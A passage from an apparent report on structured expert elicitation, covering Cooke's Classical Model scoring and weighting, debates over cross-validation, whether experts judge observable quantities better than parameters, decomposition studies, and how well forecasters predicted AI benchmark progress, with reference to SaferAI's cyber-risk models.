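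Take ten seed questions, with two true values below the expert's 90% intervals, two above, and three on each side of the median inside them. The calculation is 2 × 10 × (0.4 log 4 + 0.6 log ⅔) = 6.2, which gives a score of about 0.10. With three values outside on each side and two in each middle interval, the result is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002. Other patterns give these scores:

| True values below the 5% quantile, between it and the median, between the median and the 95% quantile, and above | Statistical accuracy |
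|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 0, 3, 3, 4 | 0.008 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0 | 0.001 |

The best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect match would require half a true value to fall below the 5% quantile. Four misses lower the score much more if they are all on the same side. In the last row, all ten true values are inside the expert's 90% intervals, but the expert's median is too low every time.

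### How little ten questions can distinguish

An expert with four misses has missed four times as often as expected, yet scores 0.10, which is above 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise against reading much into differences between scores above that threshold. They describe two experts who gave identical answers to ten questions, except that four of the first expert's medians were exactly right. Because a true value equal to the median counts as in the lower interval, the first expert scored 0.39 and the second 0.83.

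The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation for so few questions. The exact probability of a result at least as far from the expected shares as 2, 3, 3, 2 is about 6%, not 10%.

A larger problem is that an overconfident expert can easily score well by chance. Suppose an expert's 90% intervals contain the true value 70% of the time. With ten questions, this expert has a 38% chance of missing two or fewer, which would look respectable. With 50 questions, it is much easier to tell this expert from a calibrated one, because the overconfident expert has a 4% chance of missing nine or fewer and the calibrated expert has about a 2% chance of missing ten or more. Few panels could answer 50 seed questions on top of the study's own questions. Cooke originally advised using eight to ten. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, which is better, but chance still has a large effect on the results.

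Ten questions are therefore enough to identify an expert who is badly wrong about their own uncertainty, but too few to establish whether an expert's 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time or only 80%.

### From scores to weights

The Classical Model also gives each expert an information score. For each question, the analyst takes a range slightly wider than the one covering all the experts' answers, spreads the expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals, and calculates the information of the resulting distribution relative to a uniform distribution over the whole range. The information score is the average over the questions. If the range is 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, even though their 90% interval is three times as wide, because they put 45% of the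 probability between 15 and 17.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Suppose three experts have statistical accuracy scores of 0.83, 0.10 and 0.002 and information scores of 0.55, 1.14 and 2. Their weights are 79%, 20% and less than 1%. Accuracy dominates because it can vary by a factor of thousands within a panel, whereas information usually varies by a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for very poor accuracy by giving very narrow distributions. But only two more hits out of ten give the first expert four times the weight of the second.

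The analyst also sets a cutoff and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below it. Without a cutoff, an expert might be able to gain weight in the long run by misstating their beliefs. The theory does not determine the cutoff, so the analyst tries each possibility and keeps the one whose combined distribution has the highest product of scores.

This often leaves only one expert, as it did for the chicken model and for 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. They tell worried clients that zero weight does not mean zero value, because other experts have already contributed the same knowledge. That is a good answer if the excluded expert broadly agrees with the others, but it is less convincing if the expert disagrees for a good reason and had bad luck on two seed questions.

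### How experts have scored

Most experts score poorly on calibration. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 panels from 2006 to March 2015, on topics ranging from volcanoes to child health insurance. Only 87 of about 320 experts scored above 0.05, and about a fifth of the panels had no expert who did. More than half of the experts scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. With ten questions, a score below 0.0001 takes about seven misses if some fall above the expert's ranges and some below. Hanea and Nane found much the same in the earlier panels, where 73% of 322 experts scored below 0.05. If all of them had been calibrated, only about 5% would have scored that low.

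Averaging the experts' distributions helps a great deal, even without weights. The average is wide where experts disagree, which makes up for some of their overconfidence. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke report that the equally weighted average scored above 0.05 in 32 of the same 33 panels. It did somewhat worse in the 45 earlier panels, scoring 0.05 or less in seven.

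Averaging experts' quantiles can give a very different result from averaging their probabilities. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the quantiles gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities spreads the probability over both intervals. Colson and Cooke report that averaged quantiles scored below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 panels. SaferAI takes each simulation run from one randomly chosen expert, which amounts to averaging the probabilities and so avoids this problem.

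### Testing the weights on other questions

Performance weights almost always beat equal weights on the seed questions that determined them, but this is weak evidence because the analyst chose the cutoff to do well on those questions. Cross-validation is a fairer test, in which the analyst calculates weights from some of the seed questions and tests the weighted combination on the rest.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, took 13 panels with at least 16 seed questions each, split each panel's questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Eggstaff and colleagues later tried every possible split of the questions in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45 of them.

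Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights and 20% to test them, then averaged the results over all such splits. They scored each method by the product of its accuracy and information. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. The typical advantage of performance weights was a factor of 1.4, compared with 3.4 on the questions used to set the weights. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the test to 49 panels with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

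This is good evidence that the weights measure something real. In the 49 panels, though, performance weights had a lower average accuracy score on the test questions than equal weights (0.43 versus 0.54). They scored better overall because their distributions were narrower, and so more informative, by enough to outweigh the lower accuracy. Someone who mainly wants parameters with well-calibrated uncertainty might reasonably prefer equal weights.

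The test questions also reveal only large errors. If a panel had ten seed questions, the test set has two, and missing one of them still gives a score of about 0.19.

### The critics and Cooke's replies

Robert Clemen first tested whether the advantage of performance weights holds on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the answer to the removed question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

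Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts did equally well, so each gets half the weight and their average is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight based on the other nine tosses, and the new average gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head gives the missing head a 32% chance too, so the prediction is always biased against the missing result.

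He is right about the bias, but the example also shows how much one question can change the weights. Cooke acknowledges that removing one of ten seed questions commonly changes the combination's accuracy score by a factor of two or three. A panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi calculated weights from every possible set of 13 questions, and eight experts received some weight at least once. Seven of those eight received no weight from some sets and all of the weight from others. They conclude that cross-validation supports the weighting method but not any particular set of weights, and an analyst who runs one panel has only one set of weights.

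The researchers also disagree about the calculations. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016), Cooke shows that many of Lin and Cheng's scores do not match the published ones, and that six of their 28 studies cannot be identified with confidence. He also reports that another group's program chose the cutoff incorrectly. Eggstaff's program had a few errors too, which were found after publication. Colson and Cooke corrected them before using the program. Cooke is an author of most of the favourable evaluations, but others can check them because the data are public.

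Another objection is that differences between experts might be noise, since an expert could be tired that day or happen to know about the seed questions the analyst chose. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times per panel. If the differences were only noise, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance would produce that result in only two or three panels. Cooke and his colleagues estimate that noise could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

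So some experts are better than others at expressing their uncertainty, at least within one set of questions. But the authors admit that the cross-validation results might not extend to the questions of interest if the differences come from circumstances specific to the seed questions.

Bolger and Rowe (2015) continued the argument over weighting with a critical evaluation of the practice, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, objected that they had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform. Those data show that weights are of some use, but not whether the gain justifies the effort. Cooke and Goossens estimate that most studies take one to three months of a person's work, partly because good seed questions are hard to find.

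### What a good score licenses

A good score is evidence that an expert will also do well on similar questions. General knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are not similar enough to questions in the expert's field. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review cites a 1988 study in which experts did no better on general knowledge questions than other people, and their scores did not predict how well they did in their own fields.

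Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that ask for forecasts in the same field as the questions of interest. For a study of how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, they suggest asking about recent years just before the official figures appear. They consider past values from the same field or forecasts from a neighbouring one reasonable substitutes, and past values from a neighbouring field a last resort. They also want the seed questions to have exactly the same format as the questions of interest. In two studies, experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities vary together. If an inversion relies on both kinds of answer, a good score on the quantiles is therefore no reason to trust the correlations.

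Two panels show how seed questions can fall short. Experts on space debris estimated how many tracked pieces entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986, so that analysts could judge their forecasts for the next ten years. Cooke and Goossens report that the experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, while the real numbers varied almost randomly. The scores mostly measured how well that assumption fitted the past. In a study of Dutch dikes, the seed questions concerned errors in predicting water levels about 2 m above the baseline, while the analysts wanted answers to the same questions for levels above 3.5 m. The experts did reasonably well on the seed questions, but whether their skill extends to the higher levels depends on whether water behaves in the same way there.

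Analysts can rarely check experts' answers to the questions of interest. They could in a study for a property investor, where the seed questions concerned office rents in large Dutch cities and the questions of interest concerned the rents of the investor's own buildings. The analysts collected the actual rents a year later. In Cooke's test of this panel, weights derived from the first half of all the questions had an accuracy score of 0.35 on the second half, compared with 0.18 for equal weights. That is encouraging, but questions about the rents of particular buildings a year ahead are similar to questions about city rents.

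A parameter obtained by inversion also depends on a model, but problems can arise before the model is used, as they did with the nuclear study's soil panel. Its four experts answered 31 seed questions, and the best expert and both combinations all scored 0.0001. Cooke and Goossens re-examined the questions, found no satisfactory explanation, and attributed the result to the small panel and bad luck.

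The panel on rain-driven deposition, whose combined answers the inversion matched closely, also did badly. Its equally weighted combination scored only 0.001 on 19 seed questions. Cooke and Goossens describe equal weighting as the joint study's approach.

Even a high calibration score would not directly show that the parameters are calibrated. The score treats the questions as independent, but a parameter such as the slope in the loss model depends on how the errors in different answers are related. A high score justifies some trust in the inputs to an inversion, but the analyst still needs separate evidence for the equations and correlations or, as French proposes, a test of the expert and model together.

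### Fair tests for rare and unprecedented events

Experts can't be tested directly on an event that has never happened, and seed questions about other rare events don't help much. Suppose an expert gives each of ten independent events a 1% chance, and none of them happens. That result has a 90% chance if the expert is right, but still a 60% chance if the true probability of each event is 5%. Questions about counts are more informative. For example, asking how many of 10,000 pumps failed last year can reveal an error that ten questions about single pumps would miss.

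A better approach is to find measurable quantities that call for the same reasoning. Hanea and Nane mention a study of a parasite that had just begun to infect a new species of oyster. Nobody had data on that combination, so the analysts asked experts about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Those questions require the same knowledge of parasites and oysters, and experts are similarly unsure how far one case resembles another. Toxicologists reason this way when they use animal results to judge the danger to people. But experts who score well on the known combinations could still misjudge the new one if it differs in some unexpected way.

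Some questions are about counterfactuals. In a study of the Great Lakes, nine experts estimated what fishing and other activities would have been worth if ships had never brought in invasive species. The seed questions were about actual figures for 2006 that government agencies had not yet published. Accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, so the test clearly identified experts who did not know the limits of their knowledge. It did not test whether the others could judge the effect of removing the species, because all the seed questions were about lakes that had them. Seed questions about past invasions or eradications, with measurements from before and after, would have come closer to testing this. Any estimate of uplift has the same problem, because it also compares the actual world with one that nobody observes.

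If analysts take their seed questions from famous disasters, most of the true values will be unusually high, and a calibrated expert who did not know how the cases were selected will seem to guess low. A fairer method is to define a list of cases first, including those where little happened, and draw from it without looking at the outcomes. The cases should also have separate causes. The dike study had 47 measured values, but many came from the same measuring stations and tested the same answer repeatedly. Cooke and Goossens therefore counted them as ten when comparing the experts with those in other studies.

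Even good seed questions provide little evidence about how well experts judge extremes. If a calibrated expert answers ten questions, an average of only 0.5 of the ten true values should fall above the expert's 95% quantiles. If a risk model depends on the 99.9% quantile, testing it directly would take thousands of questions. The analyst has to get the part of the tail that the questions can't test from a model or an assumption, and should tell the reader that no expert's score supports it.

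Sometimes no suitable seed questions exist. Cooke and Goossens argue that real expertise on a subject implies related theories and measurements, which analysts can use to make seed questions, so if nobody can think of any, there is reason to doubt that anyone has the expertise. In such cases, they recommend a more modest aim, such as surveying what the experts believe, instead of claiming a scientifically validated combination of their judgements.

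## Whether experts answer better about observable quantities than about parameters

Probability inversion assumes that experts give better answers about observable quantities than about parameters. This premise is hard to test because seed questions cannot score answers about parameters that nobody can measure. A fair test would ask the same experts both kinds of question, run both sets of answers through the same model, and compare the predictions with measurements. Few researchers have come close to doing this, and the case for the premise still rests mostly on argument.

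### What the guidelines recommend

Experts may have no opinion about an abstract parameter, and *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) notes that an analyst who asks about one may first have to teach them some statistics. But *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of the field, gives repeated yes-or-no trials, such as coin tosses, as an exception. The parameter there is the long-run share of successes, so it is reasonable to ask about it directly.

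In *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues reviewed 16 sets of guidelines from fields including nuclear safety, ecology and insurance. Five recommend asking only about quantities that are observable in principle. Three accept direct questions about model parameters, such as odds ratios, if the parameters are well defined and the experts understand them. The disagreement is smaller than these counts suggest, because the supplementary *Review of SEE guidelines* lists one of the three among the five, and lists only the European Food Safety Authority's guidelines as advising against direct questions about parameters. It records no position on the matter for nine of the 16.

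An event's odds are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio compares the odds under two conditions. A drug with an odds ratio of 2 for recovery raises a 20% chance of recovery to 33%, a 50% chance to 67%, and a 90% chance to 95%. A doctor might know some of those percentages from experience without having thought about the ratio. There is also some evidence that people find odds harder to use than probabilities. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, found that 29 of 36 people were better calibrated when they forecast real events in probabilities than in odds.

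An odds ratio is observable in the Delft sense. Someone could give a drug to 10,000 patients, withhold it from another 10,000, count the recoveries in each group and calculate the ratio. Bojke and colleagues class it as unobservable because it is a complicated function of the data. They count a simple probability as observable, but Cooke and Goossens do not. So part of the dispute is about which quantities are easy to think about, rather than which anyone could measure. The soil model's transfer coefficients are a harder case, because they have no meaning without the model's imaginary boxes.

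People can sometimes handle statistical terms better than the guidelines assume. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six ways of asking how quantities vary together, and asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate. This counts against routinely replacing such questions with ones about conditional probabilities. The study scored answers against true correlations, so it does not show that people can judge parameters that have no true value. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that averaging correlation estimates from several methods or several experts can improve accuracy, so an analyst who needs a correlation for an inversion has good reason to ask in more than one way.

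*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) recommends asking experts about simple observable quantities where possible, and not asking directly for ratios or regression coefficients. Bojke and colleagues say they believe this "despite the lack of empirical evidence", and they found the same lack for almost every other choice in designing an elicitation. Where existing guidelines agreed, they took the agreement as best practice. That is sensible when advice has to be given, but agreement among guidelines is weak evidence if none of them was based on a test of the point.

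Their own experimental design could test this by comparing questions about observable quantities with questions about parameters, which none of their experiments did. Participants learned about a medical treatment from simulated patients, so the researchers knew exactly what each person had seen and what distribution those observations justified. In one experiment, participants had to extrapolate to groups of patients with different success rates, and this did not seem to make their answers more biased.

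### Prior-predictive elicitation

Statisticians have their own version of the Delft rule. In prior-predictive elicitation, experts describe the data they would expect to see, and the analyst looks for a prior that predicts such data. The model's predictions before any data arrive are

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ,

where θ stands for the parameters, p(θ) is the prior, and p(y | θ) is the likelihood of the data y. The integral averages the model's predictions over the prior.

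This average combines uncertainty about the parameters with random variation in the data, and one answer may not separate them. Suppose an expert gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss. The expert may be sure that the coin is fair, or may think it equally likely to have two heads or two tails. These two priors give the same prediction for one toss. Asking about two tosses would distinguish them, because a fair coin gives the same result twice half the time and a trick coin always does. The Delft question about failures among a million pumps largely avoids the problem, since random variation almost averages out in such a large group.

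Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, developed a general method for eliciting priors. The analyst chooses a model and a family of priors, such as normal distributions with unknown means and variances, and divides the possible outcomes into ranges. The expert gives a probability for each range, and a program searches the family for the prior that best explains these probabilities. The method treats the expert's answers as imprecise, whereas inversion tries to match them exactly. It assumes the answers are scattered around the model's predictions according to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for sets of probabilities that add up to one.

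A number called α measures how closely the answers and predictions agree. If the model gives a range the probability p, the expert's answer has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / (α + 1)).

For a prediction of 30%, the standard deviation of the expert's answer is about 5 percentage points if α is 100 and about 19 if α is 5. A low α is a sign that no prior in the family represents the expert's answers well, much as an infeasible inversion is.

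Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the prior is not unique if several priors in the family give the same predictions. In a simulation with yes-or-no outcomes, they report accurate results for priors on up to five or six parameters from about 15 questions. But a normal prior on five parameters has 20 unknown numbers, which 15 probabilities alone cannot determine. Something else, such as where the search started, must have determined the rest.

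More recent methods do not assume a fixed family of distributions. *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (2024) uses a neural network to reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one. The prior can then take almost any form, but more priors can fit the same answers. The *elicito* software can repeat the search several times with the same expert information and average the resulting priors. If each prior reproduces the expert's probabilities exactly, so does the average, and the answers give no reason to prefer any of them. Reporting several runs is better than reporting one, but the runs differ because of how the program searches, and it may never find other priors that fit equally well.

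### Experiments with both kinds of question

Hartmann and colleagues tried their method on five doctoral students in computer science, using a model of how boys grow:

h(t) = h₁ − 2(h₁ − h\*) / (exp[s₀(t − t\*)] + exp[s₁(t − t\*)])

Here h(t) is height at age t, h₁ is adult height, h\* is height at an age t\* during the adolescent growth spurt, and s₀ and s₁ control how fast boys grow before and during the spurt. The students gave probabilities for boys' heights at birth and at ages 2.5, 10 and 17.5. They also answered direct questions about each parameter, after an explanation of the model. The paper gives these average values for one student, next to values that other researchers had obtained from real measurements:

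| Parameter | From measurements | From questions about heights | From questions about parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult height, h₁ (cm) | 174.6 | 174.5 | 176.2 |
| Height during the spurt, h\* (cm) | 162.9 | 162.8 | 129.1 |
| Age during the spurt, t\* (years) | 14.6 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Early growth rate, s₀ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Spurt growth rate, s₁ | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

The questions about heights gave better values for most parameters than the direct questions did. The student's direct answers for adult height had a standard deviation of about 10 cm, compared with 0.9 cm from the questions about heights. The student may have been describing how much men's heights vary instead of uncertainty about the average man's height. This mistake is easy to make with a parameter, and an expert who made it in a risk model would give far too wide a distribution.

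For the spurt growth rate, s₁, though, the direct answer was right, and the value inferred from the students' height predictions was nearly three times too high. The choice of ages can explain this. With the other parameters at their measured values, raising s₁ from 1.2 to 3.3 changes the predicted height by less than 1 cm at all four ages in the questions, but by about 5 cm at thirteen and a half. The students' answers therefore contained almost no information about s₁. An additional question about boys of 13 or 14 would have helped a great deal.

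The fit was also loose. For this student, α was 6.9 with the questions about heights and 1.2 with the direct ones. Even at 6.9, when the predicted answer was 30%, the student's answer would typically be off by 16 percentage points. All five students said they were more comfortable with the questions about heights and more confident that the resulting prior matched their beliefs.

*PriorWeaver* (Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study, with 17 participants, mostly students, who knew some statistics but had never done a Bayesian analysis. One task was to predict exam scores from hours of study and attendance, and the other was to predict gym members' weight from height and exercise. Each participant did one task with the PriorWeaver program, in which they built a dataset of imaginary people, and the other with a program in which they distributed probability over possible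 values of each parameter. Both programs showed participants the predictions that followed from their answers, so that they could revise those answers.

When asked about parameters, ten participants mostly guessed and adjusted until the predictions looked acceptable. The other seven started from observable quantities and converted them into parameters. One reasoned that a student with perfect attendance and the maximum hours of study should score 100, and concluded that both coefficients should be about 0.5. This is a rough inversion done by hand, which suggests that asking directly about parameters may leave experts to do the conversion themselves. Participants rated PriorWeaver as easier and clearer, and said that its final priors matched their knowledge better. Those priors also gave more plausible predictions, with most exam scores between 20 and 100.

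These results measure how well the priors matched people's beliefs. Xiao and colleagues did not report whether the predictions were calibrated, although both tasks came from public datasets that could have supplied real scores and weights. PriorWeaver also had extra graphics for relationships between variables, so the programs differed in more than the kind of question.

The way PriorWeaver computes priors is a further problem for getting calibrated parameters from it. It draws 50 rows at random from the imaginary dataset, fits the model to them, and repeats this 100 times. The spread of the 100 estimates determines the width of the prior. Drawing 200 rows each time would roughly halve that width, even if the participant's beliefs stayed the same. The program then fits a separate distribution to each parameter, which discards any link between them, as drawing A and B independently would in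 the plume model.

Field studies do not settle the question. O'Leary, Choy and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of three expert elicitation methods for logistic regression*, tried three methods for predicting where a threatened species of rock-wallaby lives, but with only two experts. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026), which concerns priors obtained from hypothetical samples, still treats which kinds of information lead to good inferences as an open question for designers of such tools. Overall, there is fair evidence that people without much training prefer questions about observable quantities and a little evidence that their answers to them are more plausible, but almost no studies have tested whether the resulting parameters are better calibrated.

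### Breaking a hard question into parts

Researchers have done more work on the related question of whether to ask people for a quantity directly or to ask for its parts and calculate it from them. In an early experiment, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly assigned 151 people to one kind of question or the other. Breaking the question down improved the answers, particularly where people knew little about the subject.

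MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that it could also do harm. They gave ten problems to 280 people, some of whom estimated each quantity directly while others estimated parts to be multiplied together. The table shows the typical factor by which the answers were wrong, so 1 would be perfect:

| Quantity | True value | Direct question | Broken into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
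| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Area of the United States in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
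| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question into parts improved estimates of five of the six large numbers, although the gains for shoes and trousers could easily be chance. It made estimates of three of the four small numbers worse, and those of Argentine immigration much worse. People disagreed about each part of the immigration problem as much as about the total, so splitting it replaced one hard question with several. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend breaking a question down only if people are very unsure of the answer and the parts are easier to estimate. They also warn that errors in the same direction compound. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

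People seem to have little feeling for very large numbers. The 1975 paper misprinted the number of cards sent to a radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the error.

These experiments scored best guesses, which can improve without the ranges around them becoming better calibrated. *Divide and conquer?* (1993) also tested calibration. People gave whole distributions for quantities from almanacs, either directly or through parts that they or the experimenters had chosen. Working through parts did not significantly improve the medians or the calibration. Direct answers tended to be too low, with many true values above the 99% quantiles, while answers built from parts tended to be too high, with many true values below the 1% quantiles. This is the most relevant result for someone who wants calibrated inputs, and it gives no reason to expect that narrower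 questions will correct overconfidence. Wright and colleagues likewise found that probabilities calculated from parts were no better calibrated than direct forecasts of combined events.

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports a more favourable result. Business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. Their answers were more accurate and more consistent with the related event. To estimate the probability of A by way of B, the analyst calculates

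P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

This is a weighted average of two estimates of A, so random errors in them partly cancel. An attack model instead multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, so errors can compound. SaferAI's ransomware model multiplies nine estimated factors, if the ransom and the recovery cost count as one. If each factor is 10% too high, the estimated loss is 2.4 times the true value. If the errors are independent and each is typically 10%, the estimated loss is typically wrong by about 30%. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* notes more generally that the random error in a decomposed estimate depends on the judgements that go into it.

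Researchers can run more tests cheaply with language models. niplav (2024) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 forecast 100 questions, either directly or by multiplying the probabilities of necessary steps. The average logarithmic score, for which zero is perfect, was −0.44 for direct forecasts and −0.21 for forecasts made from steps. But the instructions for direct forecasts allowed only a number, while the instructions for the other method let the model write out its reasoning. niplav suspects that more careful thinking explains the improvement. A fairer comparison would let the model write out its reasoning with both methods.

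### One broad question or many narrow ones

This research is relevant to a disagreement about SaferAI's method. In a 2026 online discussion, a commenter asked whether the method's many narrow questions were better than describing a new AI system to cybersecurity experts and asking them for the median yearly damage. The commenter expected the direct question to give better estimates.

One reason was that experts can consider effects that a simple formula leaves out. For example, if attacks become very profitable, many more criminals may attempt them. Defenders may then spend more on security, the easiest targets may run out, and governments may intervene. The commenter also objected to SaferAI's argument that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. Asking only about the parts would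 then hide that disagreement behind a formula most of them might reject.

SaferAI replied that its experts had found narrow questions easier to reason about. It also cited three older studies, including *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, but acknowledged that they might not apply to its models and that the calculation afterwards might cancel any benefit of asking narrow questions. Its stronger argument was that experts had understood even narrow questions differently, and with one broad question each of them might imagine a different scenario. SaferAI also wanted to know which factors contribute most to the risk, so that defenders can decide what to work on, and this can't be worked out from a single figure for yearly damage.

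The rule about observable quantities does not settle this, because yearly damage is as observable as the number of criminal groups. The decomposition research partly supports each side. Splitting an estimate into parts has helped with large, unfamiliar numbers, and a yearly loss of around $100 million is one. But the experts in SaferAI's study disagreed widely about some of the parts, and someone who overestimates AI's usefulness to criminals may overestimate all of them. For estimating the total, the commenter's point about missing effects seems more serious, because better answers to the narrow questions cannot correct a formula that leaves out how defenders respond. The narrow questions are clearly more useful for finding the weak points in an attack.

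The commenter accepted that explicit models make estimates easier to check, and SaferAI said it would like to use both approaches and compare them. It had not done so because experts' time is expensive. The one scenario with human experts took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. A comparison could show that an expert's narrow answers imply a yearly loss several times larger than the same expert's direct estimate, but the researchers would need outcomes to tell which was closer to the truth. They could ask half of a panel for next year's losses from several kinds of attack, ask the other half for the parts, and score both sets of 90% intervals against the actual figures.

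## How well experts have judged observable quantities in AI

If experts misjudge observable quantities, an inversion carries their errors into the model's parameters. Several sets of forecasts about AI can now be checked against results. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests. But in the experiment closest to what a risk model needs, they greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners do laboratory biology. SaferAI's models depend on both kinds of judgement, since they start from a benchmark score and end with a change in what attackers can do.

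### Test scores

The oldest large set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. For four AI results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what later happened:

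| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One event given a 9% chance could easily happen by luck. Four surprises are harder to put down to luck, but these four were related because much the same advances in language models led to all of them. If the results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would occur. If they were as closely related as possible, the chance would be that of the least likely result, 2.3%. For the domain experts, the corresponding figures are about one in 500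 and 8.6%. The superforecasters very probably expected too little progress, but the evidence that the domain experts did too is weaker.

Both groups overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The superforecasters' median was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. An analyst therefore can't correct for the errors by assuming that forecasters always underestimate new technology.

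Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but still no better than extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow changes. Even so, an analyst who can draw a trend line should compare the panel's answers with it before using them.

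A later survey had a much shorter horizon and better results. At the turn of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast where several measures would stand at the end of that year. There were 421 respondents, mostly in the early stages of AI careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their medians with the outcomes:

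| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
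| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The two best forecasts were for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, which SaferAI uses to represent attackers' AI. Some respondents had judged the exercises hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents guessed too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, also predicted too high a score: 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

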